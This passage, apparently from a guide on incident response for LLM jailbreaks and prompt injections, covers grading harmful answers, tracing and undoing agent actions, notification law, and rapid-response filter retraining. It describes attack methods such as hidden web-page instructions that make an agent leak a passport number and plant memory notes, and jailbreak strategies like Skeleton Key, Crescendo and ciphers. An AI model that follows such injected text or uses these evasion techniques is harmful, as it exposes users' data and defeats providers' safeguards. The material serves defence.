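3. Did it take an action through a tool?
4. Did altered output reach other people or systems?

A jailbreak in a plain chat window often gives the attacker only harmful help, while a prompt injection can involve everything else on the list. Suppose the travel agency has turned its help chat into an agent that can send email and change bookings. The agent reads a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page, then emails a traveller's passport number to a stranger, moves the booking to another hotel and saves a note telling itself to do the same for the next customer. The agency has to warn the traveller, correct the booking and delete the note.

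The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises responders to work out which sessions were involved, which records the model accessed and which tools it called. It also advises them to check whether any data was sent out by email or upload, and whether anyone changed the system's settings or permissions.

### Grading stored answers for harmful help

A long answer to a question about explosives may contain a full recipe or only textbook chemistry. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable Claude models they tested keep most of their ability when jailbroken, so a bizarre prompt doesn't mean the answer was useless. Providers therefore have to judge the content of the answers, and those with thousands of answers usually give most of that work to a grading model.

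In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) graded answers against a rubric listing the details a useful answer would contain. They wrote the rubric by putting each forbidden question to a model that hadn't been trained to refuse and collecting the details its answers shared. A grading model then gave each answer points for the details it contained. In their bug bounty, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average.

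Later automated tests used a lower threshold of 25% of the topics but added other conditions. A model first converted disguised text into plain English. The answer also had to pass a check for refusals, address the original harmful question and cover at least two harmful topics.

Red-teamers in the bounty found that the rubric was easier to beat than the classifiers. Some asked a harmless-sounding version of the question, and others got very long answers that scored points by mentioning many topics. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers got much higher scores than their usefulness warranted.

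A rubric can also miss a mistake that ruins a procedure. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic errors, such as a wrong temperature or solvent, in good answers about chemical weapons. The rubric score fell for only 10.5% of the errors. Their alternative, an anchored comparison, divides the task into three or four subgoals and has a model compare the answer with reference answers on each. Its score fell for 50.9% of the errors.

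Experts on chemical weapons then judged 120 pairs of answers. The anchored comparison agreed with their choice 88% of the time, and the rubric, which counts keywords, agreed 75% of the time. Picking the longer answer matched their choice 72% of the time, so the rubric was barely better than measuring length.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published graders with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the harmful question into weighted parts and scores the answer on each. On 330 answers that weren't outright refusals, it agreed with the human label 95.2% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it missed 6 of the 73 successful jailbreaks and wrongly marked 10 of the other 257 answers as successful. JailbreakBench's grader, which gave one overall verdict, was right about only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful. All 330 answers came from GPT-4o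 mini, a much weaker model than today's, so the error rates may not apply to a current incident.

Studies disagree about whether graders are too strict or too lenient. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score how usable answers on chemical and biological weapons were. The grading model ranked the answers in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), by contrast, one person read 618 answers, most of which the grader had been unsure about, and found 494 breaches where the grader had found 402. A provider therefore has to measure its grader's errors on its own traffic.

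Clearer categories also help in working out what the attacker obtained. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) adds a class for evasive answers, which don't refuse but contain no usable details. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an answer as a candidate success only if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for coverage of the rubric.

### An estimate from 2,000 flagged exchanges

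Suppose a provider has 2,000 flagged exchanges from one campaign, and its grader marks 340 of them (17%) as real help. The grader's developer states that it catches 80% of answers that give real help and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

true share = (marked share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

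(0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

An estimated 200 of the 2,000 answers the attacker obtained were useful. The grader's count of 340 is too high because the grader wrongly marks 180 of the 1,800 useless answers as useful and misses only 40 of the 200 useful ones.

To check the stated error rates, human reviewers read a random sample of 200 exchanges without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| | Grader marked | Grader didn't mark | Total |
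|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real help | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No real help | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The sample matches the developer's figures, but it contains only 20 answers that gave real help. Catching 16 of 20 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The uncertainty in the final estimate depends on how the provider uses the sample:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
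|---|---:|---:|
| Trust the stated error rates completely | 200 | 160–240 |
| Correct the count with error rates measured in the sample | 200 | 75–330 |
| Ignore the grader and use only the human labels | 200 | 120–280 |
| Apply the human findings to marked and unmarked answers separately | 200 | 135–265 |

The last method works best here. In the sample, 16 of the 34 marked answers gave real help, as did 4 of the 166 unmarked ones. The provider applies these shares to the 1,800 exchanges that nobody has read, 306 of them marked and 1,494 unmarked:

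306 × 16/34 + 1,494 × 4/166 = 144 + 36 = 180

Adding the 20 that the reviewers found gives 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that estimates of this type are more precise than those made by correcting for error rates. Lee and colleagues' correction is safer when the human labels come from different traffic, such as last month's attack, because the other methods can then be biased.

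The provider can report that about 200 answers gave real help, with a probable range of 135 to 265. It could narrow the range to about 145–255 with the same amount of reading if reviewers took 80 answers the grader marked and 120 it didn't. The grader probably missed about 40 of the 200 harmful answers. If the subject is a weapon that could kill many people, experts should go through the unmarked answers too.

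### Searching for leaks

To look for leaked data, a responder first lists the secrets the model could reach, such as its standing instructions, passwords and customers' passport numbers. Software then decodes any disguised text in the stored outputs and should search everything, including web links, for these secrets. If the model writes an image link with a passport number in the address, the reader's browser may send that number to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

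Planted marker strings make some leaks easier to find. The agency puts a different random string in its standing instructions and in each of several decoy documents. If one of these strings turns up in an output, the model almost certainly copied it, and the string identifies the source. The agency can't rule out a leak just because no string turns up, since the model may have summarised the text or copied only part of it.

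Finding text from other customers takes a broader search. The agency can search outputs for long runs of words, say twelve in a row, that also appear in another customer's records. Many matches will be harmless, such as an airline's standard terms or text the user pasted in. For the rest, the agency should check which documents the application retrieved and whether a cache returned an answer meant for someone else. The search should include unflagged outputs, because a faulty cache can affect customers who were not involved in an attack.

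Models sometimes invent what looks like leaked data. A model asked for a password may make up a plausible one, so the responder should compare it with the real password before announcing a breach.

### Rebuilding what an agent did

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send messages and control a browser. They copied the computer's disk after each action and compared the copies.

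The session transcript was the most useful trace. It gives each tool call an ID and attaches the same ID to the result, so an investigator can pair them and put them in order. OpenClaw's runtime log also lists the calls, and if a call appears there but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. The investigator has to save the log quickly, because OpenClaw deletes log files after 24 hours. Deleted transcripts stay on the disk under a new name.

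An agent can also act without a recent request from a person. OpenClaw keeps separate records of scheduled jobs and of subagents, the temporary helpers it delegates tasks to. A subagent's transcript may label the main agent's instructions as "user" messages, so a careless investigator could blame a person for an action the software initiated.

The transcript shows what the agent tried to do and the reply it received. For a payment or an email, the investigator should also check the bank's or mail server's records, because an error message can arrive after the action has succeeded.

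### Finding the text that started it

Once the responder has the sequence of actions, they next need to find the hostile text so that no other agent reads it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains a hidden instruction, so the agent completes the task but also registers an attacker's login key and wipes its own working memory. An investigator who notices the wiped memory needs to find both the page and the key, which is still active.

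AgentTracer works backwards from a suspicious tool call:

1. It finds the user request that came before the call.
2. An LLM reads the agent's recorded reasoning and links each tool call to the text that led to it.
3. It compares each call's action, target and limits with what the user asked for.
4. It follows the calls that don't fit back to their origin. If that is outside content, such as a web page, it reports an injection.

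The researchers hid 600 successful attacks among records of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the hostile text entered for 94.17% of the attacks. In a smaller comparison, it did so for 94%, compared with 76% for the best rival and 70% for OpenAI's Codex agent working directly from the logs.

These results assume that someone has already noticed the right tool call, and that the log contains the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked calls by time order instead of by reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a deployer may get less than 91% accuracy. AgentTracer also can't follow hostile code that runs inside a single tool call.

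Other methods trace one answer to a passage in a long input. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which reflect how much the model draws on each earlier token. It scores each passage by its few most influential tokens and repeats this with random subsets of the passages. In a test on one question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages it named were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. It took about ten seconds per case. The earlier *TracLLM* (2025) scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds.

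Outsiders can't see the attention weights of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues suggest analysing the same text with an open model. The result is a good lead, but it is evidence about how a different model processes the text.

A responder may also want to keep the legitimate part of a document. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the text into segments, identifies those that contain injected instructions, then finds the data that goes with them. Wang and colleagues note that this method can't find a planted false statement that contains no instruction.

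### Undoing an agent's actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The agency may be able to restore the traveller's booking, but it can't undo the email with the passport number, even if it deletes the message.

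Restoring a saved copy can erase other people's later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another person then changed it too. Restoring the old version removed both edits. Merging the versions preserved the person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

Each action an agent took in an outside system needs a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that run the compensating actions in the reverse order of the originals. If an agent created an account, gave it access to a folder and shared the folder with it, such a system would end the sharing, remove the access and delete the account. But during an attack, the responder should first cut off whatever the attacker can still use.

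Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't reverse what it did in other systems, and can make it repeat those actions. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The operator restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it has no record of having paid. It sends the money again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a separate transfer. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the survey ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The operator should therefore check with the bank before letting the agent retry.

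Some newer tools save local files and record a compensating action for each remote change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, only 27 of 435 works include any way to roll back changes.

### Where altered output persists

A hostile instruction can keep working after the responder removes the page it came from, because software may have copied the instruction or the model's answer elsewhere.

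| Place | What to look for | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Response cache | Answers saved during the attack | Delete them and list the users who received them |
| Agent memory | Notes written after the hostile text arrived | Remove them, along with later notes that repeat them |
| Search index | Passages from the hostile page | Remove the page, then rebuild its entries |
| Code and settings | Changes the agent made or suggested | Reverse them and check anything built from them |
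| Scheduled jobs | New tasks, and helpers still running | Cancel them and revoke their credentials |
| Sent messages | Recipients, attachments and forwarded copies | Send a correction, since deletion may not reach every copy |
| Backups | Copies made after the attack began | Label them so that nobody restores the hostile text |

It is easy to miss copies of a text when cleaning an agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps daily notes and instructs the agent to read the two most recent at the start of each session. It also adds a separate memory file to the standing instructions, and may keep searchable copies of both the notes and the file in a database. Deleting a sentence from today's note could leave it in the memory file and the database.

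*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside action to the record that caused it, which makes the cleanup much easier. When the agency finds the false note in its agent's memory, it can use these links to list every booking and message that resulted from the note.

### Why replaying a prompt proves little

If nobody kept the original answer, a responder can send the prompt again, but the new answer may differ from the one the attacker received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list things that can change the result, including the model version, its settings, the retrieved documents, the state of the tools and the randomness in how the model generates text. The provider may also have updated the model without telling its customers.

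If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 replays all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a run of refusals doesn't show that the attacker got nothing. A harmful reply to a replay shows that the model can give such an answer, but the attacker may have received a different one. Replay is more useful for testing an explanation. If an agent often leaks data with a suspect paragraph in its input and never does without it, that paragraph is probably the cause.

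Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable record of the exact model, settings and retrieved data used to produce each output. Only the provider can examine the model's weights and training data, so without this record an outside regulator may have only transcripts and a model that has since changed.

### Who must be told

The responder should first tell people who can still prevent harm, such as a traveller whose passport number leaked, a company whose network the attacker has entered, or anyone who relied on an altered answer. The law may require other reports, but most of these requirements depend on the resulting harm or on whether personal data was involved.

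According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider and the authorities. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess credit, but a travel agency's help chat would not normally count. A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act takes effect in stages, so a company has to check which duties already apply to it.

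California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Misuse by a customer counts only if the model contributed to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions therefore doesn't count if nobody uses them.

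Data-breach laws are much more likely to apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers unauthorised changes to personal data as well as leaks. It gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The European Commission proposed relaxing these rules in November 2025, so a company should check the current text. US states have their own laws, which generally cover specific kinds of data, such as passport numbers in California.

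| Event | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Data-breach law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak produces weapon instructions that nobody uses | Usually no | No | No |
| Those instructions contribute to mass deaths | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes, for covered models | No |
| A help chat reveals a customer's passport number | Usually no | No | Usually yes |
| A model reveals standing instructions without personal data | No | No | No |
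| An agent wrongly changes customers' records | Only if serious harm follows and the system is covered | No | Often in the EU, less often in the US |
| A thief uses a stolen key for harmless requests | No | No | Only if the key exposed personal data |

Contracts often fill some of these gaps. A deployer may have promised to tell its customers about any security incident. Under the GDPR, a provider that processes data on a deployer's behalf must report a breach to the deployer without undue delay. A provider can also report voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it told government authorities about the chikungunya platform.

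A deadline may arrive before the investigation is finished. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating how confident the investigators are in each finding. The travel agency might report that its agent definitely sent one passport number to a stranger, that the hotel's web page probably caused it, and that it doesn't yet know whether other customers were affected.

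## Updating the input filter after an attack

The responder can also use the saved exchanges to see how the attacker got past the filter. Blocking the exact prompt stops only people who copy it word for word, so the provider needs a filter that catches the whole class of attack, including versions nobody has sent yet.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to build an input filter from very few examples. They observed that no defence has stopped every jailbreak, and that attackers publicly broke some of the best defences within hours of release. They therefore accept that some attacks will succeed, and concentrate on noticing them and updating the filter quickly.

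### From one attack to a new filter

The first five steps below follow Peng and colleagues' method. A provider then has to test and release the result.

1. Collect attacks that worked. The provider can judge answers after sending them, using checks that are too slow to run while a customer waits.
2. Write variants. An LLM receives one observed attack and a different harmful request. It summarises the attacker's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request. Peng and colleagues generated about 1,000 variants of each strategy.
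3. Add harmless prompts. The researchers used 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants, and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Retrain the filter on the mixture. They went through the data once and trained only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computing than retraining the whole model.
5. Reset the threshold so that the filter refuses as many harmless requests as before.
6. Test the new filter on attacks and harmless requests that it hasn't seen.
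7. Release it.

Suppose the travel agency's provider has a log of the conversation in which a user got burglary instructions from a "retired burglar" in a novel. The LLM might write a similar conversation in which a retired forger gradually explains how to fake a passport. The harmless examples should include novelists' genuine questions about crime, or the new filter may block fiction in general.

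Some variants will be useless. One of Peng and colleagues' was meant to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. If the provider labels many such prompts as attacks, the filter will learn to refuse harmless requests. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also use the attacks they submit to corrupt the training data, so that the new filter blocks harmless requests or misses later jailbreaks. The provider should therefore inspect a sample of the variants before training on them.

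The fifth step is needed because retraining also changes the scores of harmless requests. Suppose the old filter refuses anything that scores above 0.50, which includes 100 of 100,000 harmless test requests. The retrained filter gives higher scores and would refuse 400 of them at 0.50. The provider sorts the 100,000 new scores and sets the threshold just below the 100th highest, at 0.71, which brings the refusal rate back to 0.1%. If the retrained filter catches more attacks at 0.71 than the old one did at 0.50, it has become better at telling attacks from harmless requests, rather than just refusing more requests of both kinds.

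Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold using their training data. A filter tends to give lower scores to harmless prompts it was trained on than to new harmless ones, so in live use it may refuse more harmless requests than planned. A provider should set the threshold using recent harmless requests that were kept out of training.

### Five methods compared

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark with six attack strategies. For each strategy, they prepared a variant that they did not use to update the filter.

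| Strategy | What the attacker does | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Has an LLM reword the request until it works | Adds misspellings, translated words and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of harmful answers before the request | Uses more examples |
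| Crescendo | Leads up to the forbidden subject over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request as numbers or shifted letters | Uses Morse code |

The researchers put Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used separate sets of 100 harmful requests for the training attacks, the test attacks and the unseen variants. They measured wrongful refusals on WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that Anthropic also uses to set thresholds. All five methods of updating the defence used the generated variants.

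| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | An LLM writes search patterns that match the attacks, and any match blocks a prompt | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Fine-tuned guard model | The provider retrains the filter, as described above | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Classifier on embeddings | A simple classifier sorts prompts by their embeddings | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
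| Examples in the guard's prompt | The filter reads the five most similar known attacks before it judges a prompt | Lost less on unseen variants |
| Added defensive text | The system adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on unseen variants |

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard model cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on the unseen variants. At those average reductions, an attack that had worked 50% of the time would work 0.2% of the time, and a variant with the same initial success rate would work 3.2% of the time.

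Text patterns cut the success rate on the same attacks more than fifteenfold after one example. They did worse on the variants, probably because a pattern matches characters rather than meaning. A pattern that looks for long runs of numbers can catch a request encoded as numbers, but not one in Morse code, which contains only dots and dashes. The researchers also made the LLM revise any pattern that matched a known harmless prompt, which favours narrow patterns. A fine-tuned model can respond to broader features, such as whether a message is encoded at all.

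Generating more variants helped the fine-tuned model most. When the researchers trained it on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, it was about 1.3%. More variants only roughly halved the attack success rates against text patterns and the embedding classifier, and they hardly improved the defensive text. Using the strongest LLM instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced successful attacks on the fine-tuned model by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from one LLM to the next. A provider with a limited budget should therefore spend it on more variants before using a stronger LLM to write them.

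Refusals may rise more in practice than they did in this test. The harmless training prompts, like the test prompts, came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen before, so retraining partly taught it what WildChat looks like. The researchers also chose the unseen variants in advance, so the 93.6% applies to attackers who make one predictable change. Attackers who keep adjusting their prompts to the updated filter could succeed more often.

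### Later tests and use in production

Anthropic repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half and tested the retrained classifier on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark, because the later prompts came from people who were still inventing new attacks. But they were trying to beat the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how they would have adapted to the new one.

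The update also raised the false positive rate on biology questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few customers ask such questions, so a provider's overall refusal rate might barely change while biologists get a fifth more refusals. Anthropic expects that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably fix this.

Anthropic has used rapid response in production since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of reinforcing the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on its severity. The company can also change the written rules behind its classifiers and generate new training data from them, as Sharma and colleagues describe. Changing the rules is suitable when an attack involves a subject they don't cover. If the rules already cover the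 subject and the attack only disguises it in a new way, training on variants of the attack is more suitable.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes what OpenAI calls a rapid response loop for its Atlas browser. An automated attacker searches for prompt injections that work on the browser's agent, and OpenAI can also imitate techniques it sees outsiders using. OpenAI uses the results to train the model and to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

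Filters also need updates even without a specific incident, because the mix of attacks changes. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the filter every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the filter that was never retrained. Retraining with a correct label for every request did no better. But the method needs a good initial filter, because a filter that labels an attack as harmless and then trains on that label reinforces its mistake. When people labelled only the first week of data, the self-trained filter caught 97.5% at a false positive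 rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% for a filter that was never retrained.

Results on this data probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 prompts from one website, each combined with a harmful question, so the filter could often recognise a new week's attacks by wording it had already seen. On two kinds of machine-generated attack that weren't in the data, the filter caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

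Piet and colleagues looked for such attacks by examining what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, their system replaces the harmful question with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds, the rest of the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks that the self-taught filter had mostly missed. The researchers consider its false positive rate of about 1% too high for automatic retraining, but analysts could use it to find the first examples of a new attack, which could then be used to generate variants.

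*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. The filter reached its best results on new waves of attacks after a median of two training steps, although the hardest wave took 38. It also kept its accuracy on familiar material. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that a harmful request that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. Its own system looks for the filter's failures in live traffic, with a small amount of human confirmation. Both designs show that a filter can now learn from an attack quickly, but that finding the attack is harder.

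### When a fast update is too late

Rapid response works only if the provider notices the attack, the first successful attempts do tolerable damage, and the provider updates the filter before the method spreads.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a grading model judged every attack, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct. A real provider's grader makes mistakes, and the provider may have no text to grade if the customer has zero data retention. Attackers who never share their jailbreaks are especially hard to notice. To find jailbreaks it would otherwise miss, Anthropic also hires companies to watch public forums and black markets, and pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across many weapons questions. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one, the highest reward is $520 an hour. A criminal buyer might offer more, so Anthropic watches for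 signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

Retraining is the fastest part of the response to an attack. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and 1 to 2 hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days. The company's plan allows 1 to 10 days for most adjustments to a classifier, and weeks or months if an attack requires a new kind of defence.

Those days matter if a jailbreak is spreading. Suppose people use it successfully 10 times on the first day and the number doubles every day:

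| Update arrives after | Successful uses by then |
|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 10 |
| 3 days | 70 |
| 7 days | 1,270 |
| 10 days | 10,230 |

A real jailbreak wouldn't keep doubling indefinitely, but a provider can't assume that the tenth day will be like the first.

Whether the early successes are tolerable depends on the harm they could cause. In May 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak for its protected weapons topics would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic considers this acceptable mainly because it believes that an amateur building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as problems come up. But someone who already knew what to ask could ask all those questions in one day. Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and that its protection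 is weaker in such cases.

Malware can also cause harm before an update is ready. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The developer may have uploaded it to see whether antivirus programs caught it, so its appearance there doesn't prove that it had already infected anyone. But even if Anthropic had noticed the request at once, its fastest retraining and evaluation would have taken most of those two hours.

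| Harm | How much a fast update helps |
|---|---|
| Spam or fake reviews | A lot, because each message does little damage |
| A weapons project that needs months of advice | It interrupts the project, unless the attacker got enough at the start |
| One missing step in making a weapon | Not at all, once the model has supplied it |
| Working malware | It stops later versions but not the copy the attacker has |
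| A hidden instruction that leaks a passport number | It protects the next traveller but not the first |
| Distillation or use of a stolen key | Very little, because the requests may be harmless |

For the most serious of these harms, the provider needs a filter that is already hard to beat, since rapid response can only repair the gaps. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one answer can do substantial harm.

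### Releasing the new filter safely

A hurried filter update can let old attacks through again or block many legitimate customers, so the provider should keep two permanent test sets for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. One set holds past attacks, and the other holds harmless requests that earlier filters refused by mistake.

Anthropic tested its classifiers on attacks from its bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. An earlier version blocked 93.1% of them, and the version it was preparing to release in May 2025 blocked 98.3%. Anthropic also made 10,000 test prompts by applying known disguises to 25 harmful biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of these prompts.

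The past attacks are a fair test only if the filter hasn't been trained on them or on close variants. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. If the same person's attacks appear in both the training and test sets, a filter can score well by recognising that person's habits.

The provider should check the harmless set separately for each type of customer, since an unchanged average can hide a problem like the one Anthropic found with biology. It should also remove names and secrets before storing customers' requests for years.

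After these tests, the provider can run the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with its probe system. The most informative requests are those on which the old and new filters disagree. Here are invented figures for one day:

| | New filter allows | New filter refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old filter allows | 9,988,500 | 1,500 |
| Old filter refuses | 1,000 | 9,000 |

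The total number of refusals rises by only 5%, from 10,000 to 10,500, but the new filter refuses 1,500 requests that the old one allowed and allows 1,000 that the old one refused. Reviewers could read 200 of the newly refused requests to see how many are attacks. They should also read some of the newly allowed ones, in case the new filter no longer catches an older attack.

A month is too long to wait if people are already using a jailbreak. At this volume, a six-hour trial would produce about 375 newly refused requests, which is enough to reveal a serious mistake. But a trial at night may miss customers who work during the day, so the provider should keep comparing the filters after release.

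In a staged release, the new filter starts blocking for perhaps 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. The provider should assign whole accounts to the new filter rather than individual requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the old filter. The update also has to reach every cloud service that sells the model, because attackers can move to one that hasn't been updated.

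During the first stage, the jailbreak still works for the other 99% of accounts. For a dangerous attack, the provider can release a narrow text pattern to everyone within the hour while the retrained filter goes through the slower stages. The pattern blocks close copies immediately, and the retrained filter catches variants later. Peng and colleagues didn't test this combination, but it uses each method for the inputs it handled well. A person can also read a pattern before its release, and deleting it afterwards is much easier than removing one learned behavior from a trained model.

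The provider should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the new filter, such as a doubling of refusals in any large customer group. It has to restore the old model and the old threshold together, because the old model with the threshold left at 0.71 would miss every attack it scored between 0.50 and 0.71. Restoring the old filter also makes the API vulnerable again to the attack that prompted the update, so the text pattern should stay in place until a corrected filter is ready.

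### Classifiers built after particular cases

Sometimes an incident exposes a kind of abuse that no existing filter looks for. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal's instructions to the agent falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity, along with a second detection method for its standard enforcement.

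In another case, a seller with little apparent skill used Claude to build ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic responded with new ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware. After finding North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs under false identities, it improved its tools for matching accounts with known signs of such groups. This change relies little on the text of prompts, because requests for help with a job interview or a web page look the same whoever sends them.

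Variants are harder to generate for cases like the data thefts than for a jailbreak. A new cover story is easy to write, but the crime consists of many steps that a legitimate security tester also takes. The harmless half of the training data therefore needs complete examples of authorised tests, or the classifier will mostly learn to flag security work.

In June 2026, Anthropic published its study of 832 banned accounts and reported that the findings had helped shape its safeguards. It said its most capable models now had protections to detect and block activities such as developing malware and stealing data in bulk. The two August cases involved the same activities, but Anthropic didn't say whether the new protections were developed from the classifier it had started then. It also gave no figures for how much abuse the protections catch or how many security professionals they wrongly block.

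The number of banned accounts can't settle the question either, because a better detector leads to more bans even if the amount of abuse stays the same. To show that a classifier built after an incident works, a provider would have to publish the classifier's results on later attacks of the same kind and its false positive rate on authorised security tests.

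## Adversarial training of the model

Besides updating its filters, a provider can use adversarial training to make the model itself harder to attack. The provider searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains the model to respond well to them. Updating a filter doesn't change the model, so an attack that gets past the new filter works as well as before.

### The objective

Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Its goal fits in one formula:

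min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the travel agency's case |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which training changes | The weights of the agent's model |
| x | An ordinary input | A refund question and a hotel's web page |
| y | The good response to it | An answer to the refund question |
| A(x) | Every altered version the attacker could produce | The same page with any hidden text added |
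| x′ | One of those versions | A page with an instruction to email a passport number |
| L | The loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the good response | High if the agent would probably send the email |

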